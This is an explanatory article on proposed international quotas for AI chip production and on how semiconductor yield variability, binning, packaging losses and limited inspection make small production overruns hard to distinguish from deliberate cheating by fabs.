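# Yield variability and small overruns of AI chip production quotas

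## Production quotas for AI chips and why small overruns matter

An AI chip production quota limits how many AI chips a factory, company or country may make in a given period. These chips, called accelerators, perform the many multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. The best known is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. No AI chip production quota is in force anywhere. The idea comes from researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. They focus on chips because a large training run needs thousands of accelerators and very few factories can make them.

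Governments and producers have long set output quotas for other goods, such as controlled drugs and crude oil. An oil producer nearing its limit can close a valve, but a chip factory, or fab, can't adjust its output so directly. It decides how many silicon wafers to start processing, and learns from tests months later how many of the chips on them work. The share that works, called the yield, varies for reasons the fab only partly controls. A fab can therefore exceed its quota by accident, or do so deliberately and blame chance.

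### Who has proposed limits

Most existing controls on AI chips restrict who may buy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a treaty version, a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that fail an international inspection standard. A production quota instead caps the total number of chips made, regardless of who buys them.

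*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of a quota. Its models are the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances according to expected legitimate use, and OPEC's coordination of oil output. Countries or blocs would allocate quotas to their own chipmakers under an international agreement. Chipmakers would need a licence to manufacture above a set threshold and would log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof digital ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. Penalties could range from fines to loss of the licence and blacklisting, which would cut a firm off from lithography machines and design software. Fines apply to "exceeding quotas or falsifying data", so the same provision covers a fab that exceeded its quota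 because of unexpectedly high yield and one that falsified its records.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards the present course of AI development as a threat to human survival. The treaty's main limit applies to the computation used to train an AI model. The coalition would enforce that limit by monitoring where chips are and what they are used for, so it would need to track new chips from the time they are made.

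Under Article VI of the draft, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and their key inputs to track every new AI chip until it is in a declared data centre. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible or has not been set up, production would stop until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. The article does not describe how inspectors would monitor a plant and includes only a bracketed note that an annex would need to do so.

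The article's last paragraph provides for an optional cap, stating that the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a stockpile that would let a country leave the agreement and build a superintelligence quickly. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could block a cap.

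Other proposals either stop short of a quota or go further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections as a way to check, among other things, that a plant makes no more than a set number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors check, partly through inventory audits, that a fab has the capacity it claims and carries out no unauthorised production. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them explained in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. This amounts to a quota of zero for training-capable chips, which removes the yield problem because a single finished chip is a breach.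 Scher and colleagues keep a similar ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring proves infeasible, but prefer to continue production for its benefits.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only two include production caps, namely the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues (on which Koopmanschap also worked) and the MIRI draft. Neither sets a tolerance for yield in its production provisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose fines without exempting small overruns, and Article VI of the MIRI draft gives neither a figure for the cap nor an allowance around it. The closest thing to a yield rule is in Article V of the draft, which counts defective chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

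### Where governments stand

No government had publicly adopted a cap on AI chip output as of December 2026, and politics had moved against such limits in the preceding months. In September, Donald Trump rejected a proposal from within the AI industry to slow the development of frontier models. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, the executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable.

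Two international meetings followed in November, and neither addressed production volumes. Ten countries, including the United States, signed a declaration that aims to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion (VOA, 2026). Days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury secretary singled out one result, an understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The chip limits the secretary described concern which accelerators China may buy and whether Chinese firms may rent computing power abroad.

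Supporters of production controls answer that the factories, at least, are easy to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chip production as considerably easier than finding chips already sold, because a handful of fabs make virtually all the high-end ones. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and expect that a regime that follows every chip from fabrication to installation would be technically sufficient today. This assumes that inspectors know how many chips there are to follow, which the way accelerators are made gives some reason to doubt.

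### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Each wafer that enters production is called a wafer start. Over months, machines build up the circuits in layers, using light to print each pattern and then etching or depositing material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. They note that a domestic supply chain is emerging in China.

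A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular dies, each the silicon for one chip. Dies for accelerators are very large, so a wafer holds only about sixty of them, compared with hundreds of the small dies used in phones. Test equipment touches each die with fine probes and runs electrical checks. Those that pass are called good dies, but a die with a few faulty units may still work as a slower product. The plant then saws the wafer apart.

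A good die needs high-bandwidth memory to become an accelerator. This memory comes in stacks of chips that feed the die data fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. A packaging plant mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a technique called CoWoS. Some packages fail further tests, and the rest go onto boards and into servers.

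The number of chips shrinks at several stages of production, so a quota has to specify the stage at which chips are counted. Wafer starts are the easiest to limit because the fab chooses how many wafers to start, but they only roughly determine the number of accelerators. An agreement is meant to limit finished accelerators, but the fab learns their number last, when it can no longer change how many wafers it started. Article VI provides for monitoring at every stage but doesn't specify which stage a production limit would apply to.

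### What counts as one chip

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so a quota on the bare number of chips would invite a fab to make fewer and faster ones. Researchers get round this with a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define it as the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 in its SXM version (the form that goes into large servers): 989 trillion floating-point operations a second, at a precision of 16 bits per number. For comparing chips that work at other precisions they also express it as "total processing performance":

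TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For an H100, the product of the first two terms is 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. A chip with twice that TPP counts as two H100-equivalents.

The unit does not count memory, which also limits what a chip can do in training. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider other properties less important than the rate of operations, although their rule for clusters limits memory separately.

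### One figure, two explanations

Suppose an agreement allows a fab to make 250,000 accelerators a quarter, each with one 814 mm² die and counting as one H100-equivalent. At the start of the quarter, the fab's forecast of its output has a standard deviation of 3%, or 7,500 chips. If it starts exactly as many wafers as should yield 250,000 good accelerators, and its errors are equally likely in either direction, it will exceed its quota in half of all quarters without intending to. If the errors are normally distributed, it will exceed the quota by more than 1%, or 2,500 chips, in about 37% of quarters.

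Suppose the fab cheats by starting 1% more wafers than its quota justifies. Its expected output is then 252,500, and it exceeds that figure in 50% of quarters, compared with 37% for an honest fab. An inspector who initially saw a 10% chance of cheating should therefore raise that estimate to about 13% after a result above 252,500. The fab could avoid overruns by aiming well below its quota, but it would then give up permitted output every quarter to guard against one with unusually high yield.

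Counting after production helps because the inspector no longer has to predict the yield, but a small overrun can still be hard to detect. If the inspector can estimate the number of good dies with a standard deviation of 1%, that is 2,500 chips, the same size as the overrun. Suppose a fab reports 250,000 accelerators and writes off another 2,500 working dies as failures. Its records would look right, and the inspector's estimate would be only one standard deviation above the reported number.

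### What 2,500 chips can do

The MIRI draft agreement gives a way to judge whether a one per cent overrun matters. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose that allowance partly because so few chips are slow. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

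The permitted cluster of 16 chips would do about 11,700 chip-days of work in two years, which 2,500 chips could do in 4.7 days. The permitted cluster would take a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22, while 2,500 chips would take a little over an hour.

| | 16 H100-equivalents | 2,500 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (approval required above this) | 7.3 days | 67 minutes |
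| 10^24 operations (prohibited above this) | 2 years | 4.7 days |

This calculation assumes that 2,500 chips work together as efficiently as 16 do, which requires fast connections between them and good engineering. But even at half that efficiency, they would exceed the prohibited threshold in under ten days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At the draft's rate, 2,500 chips would do that much in less than three weeks. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, they would cost about $78 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

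How much a small overrun matters depends on the agreement's purpose. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by two members of the group behind the hardwired pause, estimates that training a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra, among the strongest of 2026, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. By comparison, 2,500 chips are negligible, and an agreement that sought only to prevent the next frontier model could tolerate a 1% overrun. The MIRI draft sets a far lower threshold because training methods keep improving. It assumes that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a hidden stock of chips becomes more useful over time even if it never grows.

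The harm also depends on where the extra chips go. If the fab declares them and inspectors follow them to a monitored data centre, the coalition has 1% more supervised computing power than it planned for and little else to worry about. The calculation above applies to chips that escape supervision, which is why Scher and colleagues tie the risk to the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A percentage is therefore a poor guide to how serious an overrun is, because 1% of a small fab's output may be a few dozen chips.

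Diverted chips would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to locate but are unsure about one with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable for data centres of about 10 megawatts and above, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. By the same ratio, 2,500 chips would draw about 2.5 megawatts, which is below that range. A fab that diverted 2,500 chips every quarter, or 1% of its quota, would have 10,000 unmonitored chips after a year and would have no reason to keep them in one building.

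## Why the number of good chips varies

If a fab diverts 2,500 chips a quarter, the obvious innocent explanation for any trace of them is unusually good yield. This is more plausible if output also varies a lot at honest fabs. Some of the variation is chance, which nearly cancels out over the hundreds of thousands of dies a large fab makes in a quarter. Most of it comes from changes that raise or lower yield on every wafer, and these can move output by several per cent.

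### From wafer area to good dies

Geometry fixes the number of dies on a wafer. Engineers commonly use the approximation

dies per wafer = π × d² / (4 × S) − π × d / √(2 × S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, where rectangles don't fit a circle. For a 300 mm wafer and the hypothetical fab's 814 mm² die, the terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies. The rim costs this fab 27% of the wafer, compared with about 9% for a fab making 100 mm² dies. The exact count also depends on where the fab places the grid, but once engineers have settled the layout it is the same on every wafer. After that, output per wafer depends only on how many of the 63 dies work.

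Most of the theory of yield concerns defects, which are physical flaws that make a circuit fail, such as a particle that bridges two wires or a pinhole in an insulating layer. The defect density, D, is the average number of them per square centimetre. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley, begins with the simplest case, in which defects land independently of one another and a single defect ruins a die. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events:

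Y = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8.14 cm² has 0.814 defects on average, so the yield is 44.3%. A die of 1 cm² from the same production line would have a yield of about 90%.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles hits several neighbouring dies and leaves the rest of the wafer clean. Clustering raises the yield, because five defects on one die ruin only that die. *Economics*, a set of lecture notes from the American university UMBC, compares two wafers of 22 dies each. Twelve dies work when the defects are spread out, and 17 work when they are clustered.

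Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan (2003), in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace the usual correction to 1964, when B. T. Murphy treated the defect density itself as a random quantity. Instead of using one value of D, the engineer averages e^(−A × D) over the range of densities found on real wafers. If those densities follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative, the average works out as the negative binomial formula:

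Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α measures how evenly the defects are spread, and a small α means strong clustering. Engineers can estimate it from defect counts as α = m² / (s² − m), where m is the mean number of defects per die and s² is the variance. If defects are independent, the variance equals the mean, so α is infinite and the yield formula reduces to the Poisson one. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American chip industry adopted the yield formula with α in its 1997 technology roadmap.

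The hypothetical fab has a defect density of 0.1 per cm² and a cluster parameter of 3, so its yield is (1 + 0.814 / 3)^(−3), or 48.7%. Each wafer gives 30.7 good dies on average, so the fab needs about 8,150 wafers a quarter to make 250,000. These figures exclude wafers that break or go through the wrong step, which Leachman counts separately under "line yield", and losses in packaging.

The choice of α matters a good deal for dies this large. Bogdanov and colleagues put its typical range at about 0.3 to 7, and across that range the fab's yield would fall from 67% to 46%. The same uncertainty affects public estimates for real chips. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, the research institute Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip and calculates that the same defect density would give 12% for an 800 mm² die, which is the Poisson result. With α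 = 3, the same starting point gives 19%, or about 50% more good dies. A fab with a production history can avoid this uncertainty by measuring its yield, but an outsider who knows only the die area and a rough defect density can't.

The formula also shows how sensitive output is to defect density. If the hypothetical fab's defect density falls by 10%, from 0.1 to 0.09, its yield rises to 51.9%. The same 8,150 wafers then give 6.7% more good dies, or about 16,700 extra chips, which is more than six times the overrun of 2,500.

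### Which variations cancel out

Defects vary at several levels at once. Bogdanov and colleagues model them as a hierarchy in which the density differs between regions of a wafer, between wafers in a batch and between batches, and show that each level adds its own share to the variance of the defect count. The same approach works for a quarter's output. Take a group of similar units, such as wafers, whose yields vary independently around the average:

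relative spread of quarterly output = s / (Y × √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of yield from one unit to the next, Y is the average yield and n is the number of units in the quarter. For single dies, which either pass or fail, s is √(Y × (1 − Y)), or about 0.5.

The other inputs for the hypothetical fab are assumptions. Yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, in addition to the variation that chance alone would produce across 63 dies. Wafers travel through the plant in lots of 25, and lots differ by a further 5 points. The defect density of the whole line may also differ by 5% from what the fab expected when it planned the quarter.

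| Source of variation | Independent units in a quarter | Spread in output | In chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on single dies | about 514,000 dies | 0.14% | 360 |
| Differences between wafers (10 points) | about 8,150 wafers | 0.23% | 570 |
| Differences between lots (5 points) | about 326 lots | 0.57% | 1,420 |
| Shift in defect density shared by all wafers (5%) | 1 | 3.2% | 8,000 |

The squares of independent variations add, so dies, wafers and lots together give a spread of 0.63%, and including the shared shift brings the total to 3.3%. Almost all of the fab's uncertainty therefore comes from the shared shift. The fab may lose some dies to a bad lot in March, but with 326 lots in the quarter, a good one will probably make up for it. The combined spread from dies, wafers and lots falls with the square root of the number of lots, so doubling production would reduce it from 0.63% to 0.44%.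 A shared shift does not average out. If the whole line is 5% cleaner than expected, every additional wafer carries the same improvement, so doubling production doubles the number of unplanned chips.

The figure of 10 points for wafers is uncertain, but this has little effect on the spread in the quarter's output. A cluster parameter of 3 means that the local defect density has a standard deviation of 58% of its mean. If all of that variation were between wafers and none within them, wafer yields would differ by about 19 points, but the resulting spread in the quarter's output would still be only 0.43%.

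Production scale has a much larger effect on the spread. A fab with 1% of this production would start about 82 wafers a quarter, in three or four lots. Variation between lots alone would give a spread of 5.7%, and all four sources together would give about 7%. Small producers' output therefore varies much more as a percentage, although 7% of this fab's 2,500 chips is only about 180.

The variation thus depends on the shift in yield that wafers share, and there is good evidence that such shifts occur. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund studied yield losses at plants of five companies in Sematech, an industry research consortium. Yields changed when engineers replaced a mask, the stencil through which light prints a circuit pattern, even though both the old and new masks met their specifications. Every wafer of a product passes under such masks, so a slightly better set raises the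 yield of all of them. The plants also revised masks to fix yield problems, and did so more often with each new generation of chips.

The size of the shift is harder to justify. The shared defect density would have to be uncertain by about 4.6% for the hypothetical fab's total spread to match the 3% assumed for its forecast. A mature line might be steadier, and a shift of 2% would reduce the total spread to 1.4%. If the defect density varied independently each month instead of shifting once for the whole quarter, the 3.2% would fall to about 1.8%, because the months would partly offset one another. An agreement would need to base its figure on a plant's own record.

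Forecasts also improve as the quarter goes on. Bogdanov and colleagues describe how a fab can combine its usual distribution of defects with the counts on a particular wafer to get a better estimate for that wafer. This helps a fab foresee an overrun, but holding back wafers already on the line or scrapping good dies would be expensive, so the fab has a further reason to aim below the quota.

### New processes and sudden faults

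Yields on a new process usually start low and improve as engineers find and remove the causes of failure, which the industry calls yield learning. Leachman and Berglund fitted the losses at their plants with a simple curve:

loss after t months = initial loss × e^(−r × t)

The average loss fell by 4.4% a month in the 350 nm generation, 4.0% at 250 nm and 6.5% at 180 nm, all from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Rates varied widely between products, from 2.1% to 12% a month at 180 nm.

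Improving yield causes an overrun only when it improves faster than the fab planned for, because the fab starts fewer wafers to allow for the improvement it expects. The hypothetical fab loses 51.3% of its dies. If that loss shrinks by 4.0% a month, the yield after three months is 54.6%, and at 6.5% a month it is 58.0%. A fab that planned for the slower rate and achieved the faster one would end the quarter with 6% more good dies per wafer than planned. These rates are only a rough guide, since the plants in the survey made dies of about 0.2 to 2 cm² on much older equipment, but they suggest that an error of several per cent in the planned yield is ordinary while a process is still improving.

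Yields can also improve in jumps. At 180 nm, the first plant to cut its losses to 40% did so 31 months after the first wafers of that generation entered production, and five months later at least one plant had reached 20%. If a single plant went from a 60% to an 80% yield, it would get a third more good chips from the same number of wafers. Gains eventually become harder. After Leachman and Berglund adjusted the figures to a common die size of 0.5 cm², the surveyed plants seemed unable to cut losses to 10%, even on mature processes.

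Faults can also appear without warning. Leachman uses "excursion" for a period when a machine drifts out of control and either processes wafers wrongly or sheds too many particles. He counts excursions among systematic losses, which follow a recognisable pattern in time or on the wafer, such as dies failing near the edge. Systematic losses were larger than losses from random defects in eight of the eleven products for which he gives figures. One map in his notes combines 755 wafers with an average yield of 43.1%. He estimates that the yield would have been 51.8% with random defects alone, so eliminating the systematic losses would have raised output by a fifth.

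Excursions also make the distribution of output lopsided. Leachman's chart of yields by wafer has a long tail on the low side, because a bad fault can ruin a wafer but nothing comparable can suddenly double its yield. A fab that plans to meet its quota on average can therefore exceed it in most quarters, because its plan allows for faults that occur only occasionally. Suppose that in one quarter out of five a fault destroys 10% of production, for an average loss of 2%. If the fab starts enough wafers to average its quota of 250,000 chips, it will make about 255,100, or 2% over quota, in each of the four quarters without a fault.

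### Dies that work only in part

The yield formulas count any die with a defect as lost, but chips can be designed to tolerate faults. Bogdanov and colleagues mention spare circuits and error-correcting codes as ways to do this. Designers of AI chips can go further, because an accelerator consists largely of identical computing blocks and still works with a few switched off. The full design of the H100's die has 144 such blocks, and Nvidia sells the SXM version with 132 in use, so a die with up to 12 bad blocks can still be sold at full price.

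Switching off defective blocks can raise the yield substantially. Suppose half of all fatal defects on the hypothetical die fall in blocks that the fab can switch off. A die is lost only if it has a defect in the other half of its area, since more than 12 bad blocks on one die would be extremely rare at this defect density. The yield becomes (1 + 0.407 / 3)^(−3), or 68.3%, compared with 48.7% if only defect-free dies counted. The fab would need about 5,800 wafers for its quota instead of 8,150. Spare blocks also make output steadier, because only defects in the other half of the die affect the number of usable dies. A 5% shift in the defect density would move output by 1.8% instead of 3.2%.

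The yield of an AI chip therefore depends partly on what its maker is willing to sell. After testing, the fab or its customer sorts dies into product grades by speed, power consumption and number of working blocks, which is called binning. Nvidia also makes a slower H100, the PCIe version, with 114 blocks in use. It has roughly three quarters of the SXM version's processing speed, so it counts as about 0.75 H100-equivalents. If the hypothetical fab sold 10% of its dies in that form, its total would fall by nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.4%, with no change in the number of chips. The mix of grades can thus change the total by more than 1%, and a dishonest fab could misreport the mix as well.

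Manufacturers can also sort dies by how likely they are to last. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* draws on test data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Because defects cluster, a die that passes its test is more likely to fail early if it comes from a part of the wafer with many failures. Manufacturers can therefore group dies by the number of failed neighbours to predict which are likely to fail early. If they choose to discard the riskiest group, the number of good dies falls further.

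### Rework and the end of the quarter

A fab can sometimes save a wafer or a package by repeating a faulty step, which is called rework. For example, a fab prints each circuit pattern in a temporary light-sensitive layer before it etches the wafer. If an inspection finds the pattern out of place, the fab can strip the layer off and print it again, but once the wafer is etched the damage is permanent. Rework raises yield by saving wafers that would otherwise be lost.

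Rework also delays wafers, which matters because a quota covers a fixed period. At 8,150 wafers a quarter, the hypothetical fab finishes about 90 wafers a day, with some 2,750 good dies on them. One day's production is therefore 1.1% of the quota, slightly more than the overrun of 2,500 chips. A repair that holds four lots until the first week of the next quarter shifts about as many chips. Chips added to one quarter's count this way are missing from another's, so these shifts largely cancel out over a year, unlike the effects of a shared improvement in yield or steady cheating.

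### Losses in packaging and memory

A good die can still fail to become an accelerator, because something can go wrong each time the packaging plant attaches a part to it. If a package has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and each stack has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, all six will be attached correctly in about 94% of packages.

The stacks have the same problem, because each is a pile of memory dies that must all work and connect. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work. Suppliers can test stacks before shipping them, so most of these failures reduce the supply of memory without wasting processor dies. Failures after the stacks are attached are more expensive. Epoch AI notes that a failed package wastes more value as packages hold more silicon and memory.

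Public figures for packaging yields are rare and mostly concern Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed in its model of Huawei's production. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the share is roughly 75% for the Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies. At 80%, the hypothetical fab would need 312,500 good dies, from about 10,200 wafers, to deliver 250,000 finished accelerators. If the packaging yield then rose to 82%, output would increase by 2.5%, or 6,250 chips. The 3% forecast uncertainty is therefore realistic only for a line with very steady packaging.

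Packaging failures probably do not average out as well as independent failures would. Tegethoff and Chen studied assembled circuit boards in the 1990s and found that predictions based on independent faults underestimated yields by as much as a factor of ten, because faults were concentrated on a few boards and left the others clean, much as defects cluster on wafers. Modern packaging is very different from circuit board assembly, but in both a badly adjusted machine could spoil many units in a row.

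Shortages can further widen the gap between the number of good dies and the number of finished accelerators. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, points out that the scarcest input limits output, whether that is processor dies, memory or packaging capacity. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million of Huawei's 910Cs and almost half a million of the simpler 910Bs. They forecast only 805,000 finished Ascend chips that year, some of them with dies from TSMC, because there was not enough memory.

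Surplus dies can be stored and used later. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had built up a stock of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and used it to keep production going while SMIC's output was low. A company with such a stock can deliver more accelerators in a quarter than its fab made dies for. If a quota applied to finished accelerators, a delivery of memory could cause an overrun by letting the company finish stored dies, even in a quarter with ordinary yields.

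### What is publicly known about yields

Companies rarely publish yields for individual products, so outsiders depend on banks, journalists and analysts. Data is especially scarce for TSMC, which makes most of the chips a quota would cover. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) cites a press report that put the yield of TSMC's N3 process at 60–80% soon after mass production began in 2022. The same report gave 10–20% for Samsung's equivalent process. The paper cautions that such figures usually describe a standard test chip and that yield depends on the design.

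Test chips can be much smaller than accelerators, so comparing their yields can be misleading. If the test chip had an area of 100 mm², a yield of 60–80% would imply a yield of only about 6–23% for an 814 mm² die, using the negative binomial formula with α = 3. This does not show that TSMC's yields on AI chips are low, because processes improve after their first year and the H100 does not use N3. The hypothetical fab's defect density of 0.1 per cm² would be close to the best in Leachman's survey of older plants, where estimates ranged from 0.06 to 1.44.

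SMIC has attracted far more estimates, mainly because its yields help determine how many AI chips China can make without foreign suppliers. Most are second-hand. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) repeats a figure from the Korean outlet ChosunBiz. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* both relay a Financial Times report based on industry sources. Two banks also published estimates in 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports one, and Saleem's *Mizuho* reports the other, by the analyst Vijay Rakesh. The most recent estimate comes from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

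| Chip or process at SMIC | Yield | Who estimated it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, mid-2024 | about 20% | ChosunBiz | TrendForce |
| Ascend 910C, early 2025 | nearly 40%, with a target of 60% | Industry sources of the Financial Times | TrendForce; Tsai and Li |
| Ascend 910B, 2025 | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Morgan Stanley | Wccftech |
| Ascend 910 series, 2025 | about 30% | Mizuho | Saleem |
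| 5 nm process, 2026 | as low as 20% | Not named | American Enterprise Institute |

Yield estimates for 2025 differ by about ten percentage points. A line with a 40% yield makes a third more good dies than a line with a 30% yield from the same number of wafers. If an inspector set a wafer limit assuming a 30% yield, a fab with a 40% yield could make about 333,000 good dies instead of 250,000. Estimates for the newer 5 nm process vary even more. Wccftech reports a rumour of a 60–70% yield but is very sceptical of it, partly because another source in China called it invented.

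Some of the disagreement may come from whether "yield" refers to dies or to finished packages. If the Financial Times figure of 40% covered the whole process, and 75% of packages survived, the yield of the dies alone would be about 53%. It is also unclear how many of the chips came from SMIC. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C, and TSMC's process is more mature. Analysts also have to guess how fast SMIC is improving. Patel and colleagues call their estimates conservative, and note that even small gains in yield would let SMIC make several million Ascend dies with less of its capacity.

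SMIC's yields are low partly because it has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and has to print its finest patterns with older equipment in two, three or four passes. Each extra pass can introduce defects. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, about a dozen of which need repeated passes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* describes a shortage of spare parts and service engineers, which leads to breakdowns and defective chips. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. With α = 3, a defect density that gives a 30% yield at the larger size would give about 46% at the smaller one.

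Low yields also make output less predictable. At a 30% yield on a 665 mm² die, a 5% shift in defect density changes the number of good dies by about 5%, compared with 3.2% at the hypothetical fab. Under a quota covering both TSMC and SMIC, SMIC could therefore miss its production plan by a much wider margin without cheating, while TSMC's output would probably be easier to forecast.

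## What inspectors can count, and how accurately

SMIC's output is harder to forecast than TSMC's, but not necessarily harder to count. Forecast uncertainty is how far output may differ from what a fab planned. It comes mostly from yield and disappears once the wafers are finished, because someone can then count the chips. Measurement uncertainty is how far an inspector's figure may differ from the number of chips the fab made, and it depends mainly on what the fab lets the inspector see.

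The hypothetical fab's forecast has a standard deviation of 3%, so if it aims for 250,000 chips, it will make more than 255,000 by chance in about one quarter out of four. An inspector therefore learns very little about the fab's intentions if it declares 255,000. The inspector's own estimate has a standard deviation of 1%. If the fab declares 250,000 and the inspector estimates 255,000, the inspector has good reason to doubt the declaration, because an honest one would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

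An agreement can do little about forecast uncertainty except allow for it, but it can reduce measurement uncertainty by giving inspectors more access. How much access they need depends on which stage of production the quota applies to.

### Where a quota could apply

A quota on wafer starts limits how many wafers enter the production line. The hypothetical fab would be allowed 8,150 wafers a quarter, and since it decides how many to start, it would never exceed the limit by accident. Inspectors could count the lots as they enter the line. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests further checks to catch a fab that under-reports production, including instruments on the chip-making machines and monitoring of the materials it buys. Inspectors would also need to know what each wafer is for, because some of the processes that make AI chips also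 make phone chips. They could find out from the masks, but these carry the customer's design, which is a trade secret.

A wafer quota spares the fab from having to forecast its yield, but it leaves everyone else uncertain about chip output, which can grow while wafer starts stay the same. If the hypothetical fab's losses shrank by 4.0% a month, the average rate in one generation of the older plants that Leachman and Berglund surveyed, its yield would rise from 48.7% to 68.6% in a year. The same 8,150 wafers would then give about 352,000 good dies a quarter, or 41% more. A mature line would improve more slowly, but new chip designs would also get more computing power from the same area of silicon. The agreement could lower the wafer quota as yields rise, but inspectors would then need the yield data that counting wafers was supposed to make unnecessary, and the fab would have a reason to report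 low yields.

A quota on good dies tracks chip output more closely, but a fab with unexpectedly high yield can exceed it by accident. Good dies can be counted exactly. Before a wafer is cut, its number and the die's row and column identify each die, and the test equipment records whether it passed. However, the record belongs to the fab, and the fab or its customer sets the standard for passing.

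An inspector who doubts the record can retest some of the wafers. Given the variation between wafers assumed earlier, retesting two wafers from each of the 326 lots, or 8% of production, would estimate the quarter's good dies with a standard deviation of about 0.9%, close to the 1% assumed for the hypothetical inspector. Reducing it to 0.1% would mean retesting about 88% of the wafers. More retesting would not remove a systematic error. For example, if the test is stricter than it needs to be and the inspector uses the same test, both the original count and the inspector's count of working dies will be too low.

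Dies are also small enough to carry out of a plant unnoticed. At the normal thickness of a 300 mm wafer, 2,500 dies of 814 mm² weigh less than 4 kg. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left a former missile plant, and x-ray some of them. Guards at a chip plant would need to search bags as well as lorries.

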